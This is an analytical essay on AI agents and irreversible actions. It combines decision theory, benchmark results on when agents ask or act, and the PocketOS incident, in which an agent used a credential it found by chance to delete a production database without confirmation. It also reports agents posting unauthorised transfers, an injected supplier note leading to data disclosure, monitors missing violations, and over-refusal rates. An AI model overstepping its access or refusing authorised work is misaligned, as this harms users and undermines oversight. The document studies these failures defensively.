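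If a calculation already includes the option of asking, adding a separate penalty for irreversibility can make the decision worse. When the loss from delay is 8, deleting the archive is worth 2.5 and asking is worth 0.5. If a designer also subtracts the option value of 7 from deletion, its score falls to −4.5 and the agent asks. This counts the same benefit twice and leaves the user 2 worse off on average.

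Li supports the claim with economic theory rather than tests of AI systems, so it is unclear how many agents make the one-shot mistake. The simplest escalation model already compares acting with asking, but it leaves out other ways of learning, such as checking when someone last opened the archive or waiting until the project ends. An agent that never considers these will still commit too early in some cases.

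The same mistake can affect how an agent learns. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as expected utility predicts. Suppose a user refuses to delete the archive today because a colleague will confirm tomorrow whether anyone needs it. An agent that considers only deleting or keeping will conclude that the loss is above 200, since deletion would otherwise be worthwhile at a 5% risk. The actual loss is 150. This error makes the agent too careful, but the opposite error is dangerous. If the user approves a deletion because they believe they can recover the file, the agent may conclude that losing it permanently would hardly matter.

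Li has another argument that doesn't depend on learning, drawn from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when they are irreversible. Doubling the weight of the loss in the archive example lowers the value of deletion to −5 and leaves asking as the best choice. The extreme version is to judge each option only by its worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −140 for deletion, −1 for asking and 0 for leaving the archive alone, so the agent would never delete anything and never ask. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies such a worst-case rule and finds results similar to the standard ones, but with important differences in size.

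### If the loss is ten times larger

All of this assumes that the agent has the right value for L. Suppose it estimates the loss from deleting a needed archive at 150, but the real figure is 1,500. Deleting the archive now is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 1,500 = −65. Asking is still worth 8.5, because a user who answers correctly never loses an archive they need.

| Real loss if the user needs the archive | Delete permanently now | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who catches 80% of mistakes |
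|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 1,500 | −65 | 8.5 | −6.4 |
| 15,000 | −740 | 8.5 | −141 |

This is a better argument for caution than the claim that expected utility can't represent irreversibility. If the agent asks a reliable user when it should have acted, the user suffers at most one interruption and any harm from the delay. If it acts when it should have asked, the loss grows with L and has no upper limit. The same asymmetry applies when the agent misjudges the probability. Suppose the agent is right that the loss is 150, but the real chance that the user will need the archive is 20%. Deletion is then worth −20 and asking is worth 7.

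An agent's probabilities may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

Asking makes the agent's estimate of L less important, but only because more depends on the user's attention, as the last column of the table shows. With L = 1,500, asking a user who catches 80% of mistakes is worth −6.4, so the agent would do better to leave the archive alone. Asking becomes the better choice only if the user catches at least about 89%. If the user caught only 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, asking would be worth about −56, hardly better than deleting the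 archive without asking.

Making the deletion recoverable protects the user without relying on an answer. It is worth 9.25 whether L is 150 or 1,500, if the user discovers the need for the archive while it can still be recovered. If the user discovers only 60% of needs within a 30-day recovery period, the value falls to 6.55 for L = 150 and about −20 for L = 1,500. The agent should then keep the archive recoverable for longer, or ask before the period ends.

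### When a separate rule helps

A rule that makes the agent ask before every permanent deletion is most useful when the agent's estimates of L are unreliable. Suppose the agent estimates the loss at 20. It calculates that deletion is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it deletes the archive without asking. If the estimate is right, the user gains 0.5 compared with being asked, but if the real loss is 1,500, the user loses 73.5. The rule is therefore worthwhile if errors of that size occur in more than about one in 150 cases.

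People who want the agent to rely on expected utility can reply that it should have included this possibility. With a 1 in 148 chance that L is 1,500 instead of 20, the average L is 30, the point where deleting and asking are equally good. An agent that allows for its own errors therefore needs no rule. The rule helps when the agent doesn't know how often it makes such errors, and a record of routine approvals contains little evidence about that.

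A rule also helps an agent that doesn't plan ahead. If its software scores each action separately and picks the highest, it will make Li's one-shot mistake every time. The best remedy is to add asking and waiting to its options, but a designer who can't do that could use what Fisher and Hanemann call a shadow tax, a penalty on each irreversible action equal to the option value it would destroy. In the archive example the tax would be 7. It would have to vary by action, since keeping a thumbnail has almost no option value. A flat rule is easier to write and check, but it will produce some unnecessary prompts.

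The argument for a rule is much weaker in three situations. One is when delay can cause large losses. Li's example of pure irreversibility is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, and the price may move while the agent waits for an answer. Users can handle some of these cases by setting limits in advance, but a rule that always makes the agent wait would sometimes cause a larger loss than acting immediately.

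Asking also doesn't help when the user knows no more than the agent. If the user also thinks there is a 5% chance of needing the archive and puts the loss at 150, they will approve the deletion, and asking is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, less than the 2.5 from deleting without asking. However, a user who can't predict whether they will need an archive may still know how bad it would be to lose it. If they know the loss is 1,500, they will refuse, and asking will have prevented a deletion with an expected value of −65. The user's lack of knowledge makes asking pointless only if they can improve neither the estimated probability nor the estimated loss.

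Finally, the harm may be too small to justify asking. With a 5% risk and a saving of 10, asking is worthwhile only if the loss is above 30, and many irreversible deletions cause far smaller losses.

Estimating L accurately may matter more than adding option value to the calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. The OECD notes there is too little evidence to know whether this is typical. For the archive, changing the estimated loss from 150 to 1,500 changes the value of immediate deletion by 67.5, almost ten times the option value calculated from the lower figure.

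### What each position can accept

Option value follows from expected utility once the agent considers what it might learn, so people who favour one set of preferences at all stakes can accept it without changing their view. But they need an agent that considers asking, waiting and recoverable alternatives, and that averages over the possible values of L instead of using its best guess. The agent's approval record should also show whether the user could have reversed each action, because approval of a recoverable deletion is weak evidence that the user would approve a permanent one.

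Supporters of a separate rule must give up the argument that expected utility can't handle irreversibility. They can still defend the rule as protection against bad estimates and bad planning, and they can exempt small harms and deletions the user can undo. Those who follow Tang and colleagues have another reason for the agent to ask, since they think it needs the owner's permission even when the answer would tell it nothing new. Option value neither supports nor undermines that view. A ranked utility fits it less well, because the agent would keep waiting for permission even when the delay does more harm than the answer could prevent.

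The archive example shows why it is useful to ask users in advance how bad a loss would be. In January, a user may not know whether they will need the archive in June, but they can already say that losing it would be a loss of 1,500. Given that figure, an agent that can't reach them in June will leave the archive alone, because doing so is worth 0 and the alternative is worth −65. If the agent can reach them, it should still ask, because only then can the user say whether they need the archive.

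An independent checker can provide some of the same information without interrupting anyone. Suppose it never blocked a good deletion and missed 17% of the mistaken ones, the same rate at which auto mode's classifier missed overreach in Anthropic's test. Using it would be worth about 8.3 if the loss were 150, almost as much as asking a user who is always right. If the loss were 1,500, it would be worth about −3.2, and the agent should leave the archive alone or ask someone who knows what is in it.

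## Whether agents recognise an irreversible action before taking it

An agent can't follow a rule about permanent deletion, or give a deletion the right L, unless it recognises that the deletion is permanent. If it mistakes a permanent deletion for a routine command, it proceeds without asking the user. Models usually recognise irreversibility when a short description states it, but they do so less reliably when they have to work out the consequences during a task.

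### Changing one feature at a time

Pochampally's *DelegationBench* is the most direct test of whether agents recognise an irreversible action before taking it. Of its 156 scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs, with 12 pairs for each of four features: whether the user asked for the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether other people will see the result. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times, choosing each time to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. If a model moves a thumbnail to the Trash in all five trials but deletes it permanently in only two, irreversibility has lowered its rate of acting by 60 percentage points.

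The table shows these changes, along with how often each model asked the user in two versions of the test.

| Model | Fall in acting when the action is irreversible (points) | Fall in acting when stakes are higher (points) | Asked when judging an action | Asked when using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.3 | 40.0 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
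| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 41.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.0 | 60.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.7 | 15.0 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.7 | 41.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 | 60.0 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.7 | 53.3 | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model acted less often when the action was irreversible, but the size of the effect varied almost fourfold between models. Reacting to high stakes is a separate ability from reacting to irreversibility. The two GPT-OSS models became much more careful when the stakes were high, but hardly more careful when a mistake would be permanent.

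These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs testing stakes or reversibility also changed something else. When Pochampally excluded those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's reaction to stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 65 to 100. A model that reacts to a change may still make the wrong decision. When three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios, making an action irreversible lowered the share that a majority of them would allow by only 10 points.

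A system can score well on average and still fail to react when the situation changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model did, yet it did not respond to the stakes in any of the 12 pairs. A keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

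When asked to delete files, the models responded more to what the file was than to how alarming the instruction sounded. In one set of scenarios, the instruction said either "remove" or "permanently delete", and the file was either a disposable cache or someone's thesis. On average, the choice of file changed how often the models acted by 28 percentage points, and the choice of words changed it by 2. For sending emails, neither factor made more than one point of difference.

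### Judging an action and carrying it out

In all of these tests, someone had already picked out one action and asked the model about it. An agent carrying out a task has to notice for itself that it should ask about one of its steps.

Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools. The model could either use a tool or ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When the models didn't ask, they rarely took a safer route instead. Two reviewers checked a sample of the calls to the proposed tool and judged about 95% of them equivalent to the original action.

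Three things changed between the two versions: the model no longer saw a proposed action, it had to write its own command, and the prompt didn't mention permission. The experiment can't show how much each change mattered, but real agents often work under all three conditions, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to their behaviour. The rate of acting also depended on wording. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, it varied by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by no more than 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

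Once the models had asked, they were much better at respecting the answer. When they needed only a yes to proceed and got one, they acted in 117 of 120 cases. In a separate test, the user refused permission in 268 episodes, and no model took the forbidden action.

### When someone writes the rule down

Models also did very well when the prompt contained a rule that settled whether to act or ask. One such rule allowed the agent to move a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Pochampally gave three models 96 cases of this kind, each with all the relevant facts. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. Every error was an unnecessary question. The models made no mistakes at 17 decision points from a retail test whose policy requires the customer's confirmation before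 an important change to the database.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of written rules. The same three models had differed widely when they had to use their own judgement, but a sentence or two of policy removed nearly all that difference. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had ignored the stakes, never broke a rule.

These results are weaker evidence about rare disasters. With rules in ordinary language, the three models never acted without approval in the 324 trials that required it. By the rule of three, that would support an error rate below about 1% if the trials were independent, but they weren't, because they included repeated versions of the same cases. If a disaster is as bad as 100,000 interruptions, the error rate needs to be 1 in 100,000. The cases also gave the models every fact the rules depended on. A rule such as "ask before deleting production data" is harder to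 follow when the agent has to find out which data is in production.

### Holding back too little and too much

*AgentAbstain* tests agents that must gather information themselves. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a failed safety check or a contradictory instruction, means it should stop or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. In pairs where the reason to stop was that the action was high-stakes, the best model handled both tasks correctly 53.3% of the time and the worst 6.7%.

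Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report. The two groups contained different tasks and many changes are reversible, so this comparison is weaker evidence about irreversibility than Pochampally's matched pairs.

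An agent can take an irreversible step even after receiving information that should make it stop. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Two posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Where the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that information.

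In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models whether to proceed or hold in 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public incidents. The models erred mostly on the side of caution. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, they wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe actions but wrongly held 28.1% of authorised ones. In a scenario resembling Australia's unlawful automated debt notices, all 30 combinations chose to hold. In a second version, signed checks confirmed that a single debt notice was lawful, but 24 of the 30 still chose to hold.

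The two results are compatible because the test conditions differed. Serdar and Mertayak showed the model one action together with the evidence, and their prompt listed destructive, costly and hard-to-reverse actions among the reasons to ask. Under those conditions, models recognise danger but tend to overestimate it. The agents in *AgentAbstain* had a job to finish and were given no such list. In Pochampally's main test, which also had no list, models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back.

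The 28.1% figure is uncertain. It rises to 41.1% when labels from three independent raters are used, and falls to 19.4% when 17 scenarios in which the test software automatically added a warning are excluded. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that the authorised cases may simply have been harder.

Excessive caution is worthwhile when it prevents a serious enough harm. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 risky-looking actions, one of which is unsafe. At these rates, it asks the user about 281 safe actions and almost certainly catches the unsafe one, which is worthwhile if that action is worse than about 280 interruptions. But after that many prompts the user may have stopped reading them, in which case asking does little to prevent the unsafe action.

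### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

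The agent needed a token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single request erased the production data in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Futurism cautions that this account relies on the agent's own diagnosis, which may be wrong. Railway does confirm the deletion request and its effect.

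The agent was not asked for confirmation because it bypassed the part of Railway that requests it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same command, and a Railway employee replied by quoting the documentation's warning: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

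The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups that customers couldn't see at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

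### What would have prevented it

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent had learned from Crane's approvals, so the case isn't evidence against learned preferences, but it does show what each of the four positions would have needed.

An agent that weighed expected utility properly would have asked before deleting the volume. If losing the production database was as bad as 100,000 interruptions, deleting without asking made sense only if the agent was more than 99.999% sure that the volume held no production data. A guess can't justify that much confidence. Checking the volume's settings might have answered the question without interrupting anyone. But an agent sees a reason to ask or check only if it treats "this is only staging" as a belief that could be false. If it treats the belief as a fact, it calculates a small loss and deletes the volume, however well it knows the user's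 preferences.

A rule to ask before any permanent deletion would have been more likely to stop the agent, because it would have applied even to a staging volume. The agent would only have needed to recognise that the command would erase the volume. Crane's agent did have a written rule against irreversible commands, but by its own account the rule covered Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It also had an instruction never to guess, which helps only if the agent notices it is guessing. A rule on deletion would have needed to cover deletions by any route, and software would have needed to enforce it on a raw request to another company's servers.

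Even then, someone has to read and understand the prompt. The command identified the volume only by a long string of letters and numbers. Crane would probably have refused, since his task involved no deletion. But the customer who lost data on 13 April intended to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, so a prompt that described the production volume as "staging" could have misled him too.

Crane had also set limits in advance, as people who favour asking users directly recommend. He wrote project rules, and he believed the token could only be used to change domains. Neither restricted the agent in practice, because the rules depended on the model obeying them and the token gave access to everything in his account. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, but the website didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to the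 staging environment would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent believed.

An independent checker such as Claude Code's auto mode might well have blocked the request, since nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent was using a key it had found by chance. Neither reason depends on whether the data was in production. The checker would have needed access to the full command before it ran, however, and such checkers miss some cases.

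### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can also judge every step correctly and still miss the steps' combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would disclose the invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

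A record of past approvals makes an irreversible action harder to recognise. The user may have approved sending 50 harmless reports to the same auditor, and the 51st request looks the same. But the contents of its file came from a different source, and neither the prompt nor the record includes that information.

Deletions can combine in the same way without any attacker. If an archive has two copies, deleting the first is reversible because the other still exists, but deleting the second is permanent, even though the command may be identical. An agent that checked for a spare copy only at the start of the task would judge both deletions safe and lose the archive. L therefore depends on when the agent takes an action, and an earlier step can greatly increase it.

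Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps people notice unsafe requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
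| The same facts, with the combined effect in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. Summarising the combined effect may have helped further, by 7.9 points over the full log after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of all requests in the test were unsafe. People are likely to look less closely when dangers are rare.

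Software can do part of this job by recording which files an agent used to make each new file. A report that contains anything from the raw invoices, for example, inherits the invoices' restrictions. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built this way caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the record of those steps, it caught 16. When the monitor could block actions, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

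The agents in this test used small open models, and the monitor had complete records of their actions. When the records were incomplete, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations. When it also blocked any action it couldn't assess, agents finished 76.7% of harmless tasks.

### Making actions reversible

All of these safeguards need someone or something to spot the danger in advance. Another approach is to assume that an agent will sometimes miss it, and to make the mistake repairable. On 1 May 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted by a program would now also be recoverable for 48 hours. If that delay had been in place a week earlier, Crane could have restored his database himself, even though the agent, the token and the rules had all failed.

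Delayed deletion also changes how much an approval record can justify. Suppose that a wrong deletion is as bad as 100,000 interruptions, that people notice 99% of wrong deletions in time, and that each recovery is as bad as 50. The average loss from a mistake is then

0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 1,050.

A delay lowers the escalation threshold from 0.99999 to about 0.99905. The agent would need about 3,150 similar actions without an error to support that much confidence, instead of 300,000. At ten a day, this takes less than a year instead of 82 years, so a real approval record can be long enough for ordinary files. But the actions still have to be similar, and few people approve ten database deletions a day, so the agent should keep asking before it deletes a database.

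The delay protects only people who notice in time. Crane noticed quickly because his product stopped working. A company that closes for the weekend could find out too late if the 48 hours began on a Friday afternoon, and the loss of an old archive might go unnoticed for months. A longer delay would give people more time to notice, but it would also hold up deletions that customers want. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) describes a customer who had to wait out the 48 hours to get rid of an unused volume, because nobody at Railway could shorten them. The same inflexibility makes the delay dependable, since an agent can't waive it either.

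Snapshots, which are saved copies of an earlier state, can be restored at any time if the agent can't reach them. The backups Crane could see were within the agent's reach, because deleting the volume also deleted them. This problem is older than AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes Google deleting the systems of a $124 billion fund. Copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. A snapshot also misses any later changes, as Crane's three-month-old copy did.

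Narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach when it is wrong, though they don't make its actions reversible. An agent with a staging-only token can't change production, but it can still delete the wrong thing in staging. Someone also has to choose the right scope before knowing what the agent will try.

These protections have to cover every route to the same result, and Railway's 48-hour delay originally covered only one. Abdelwahab says Railway's built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking that agent to analyse a connection error and says it then deleted a database and the disk with its data. This is one customer's account, and the review step may not have been in place at the time.

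Agents' speed is another reason to build protection into the system. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent from deleting emails, and Crane's agent took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Keeping a copy or delaying a deletion makes it reversible because the user controls what is being deleted. The sender of a message can apologise or correct it, but the recipient has still read it. A payment may be refundable, depending on the bank or the recipient. If an agent discloses a password, the user can change it to prevent further use. A customer's medical history cannot be changed in this way, and a backup of the file does not make it private again.

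A system can delay sending a message or payment to give the user time to cancel it, as with a delayed deletion. The chance to cancel ends when the message or payment goes out, and some messages lose their value if they wait. Restoring deleted data doesn't repair everything either. PocketOS had its reservations back on Sunday, after people had spent Saturday at rental counters without a booking.

Someone still has to recognise the danger of these actions beforehand, and current models may not be much help. In Pochampally's matched pairs, the models' rate of acting changed by at most 16.7 percentage points depending on whether other people would see the result. The models may have been right about those scenarios, since most of the students would have acted in both versions of every such pair, but this finding is no reason to rely on models to notice when a message matters.

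A check is easier to place at the point where data or money leaves the system. Software that controls outgoing messages and payments can require approval for a new recipient or a large sum without analysing the whole task, and a record of where each file came from can help identify restricted data. These checks work only if the agent has no other way to send things out, and a command that can send any request to any server can also send data. Withholding credentials can block some of these routes completely. For example, an agent without access to a payment card can't pay the wrong person, but it also can't spend $20 to save an archive that expires at midnight.
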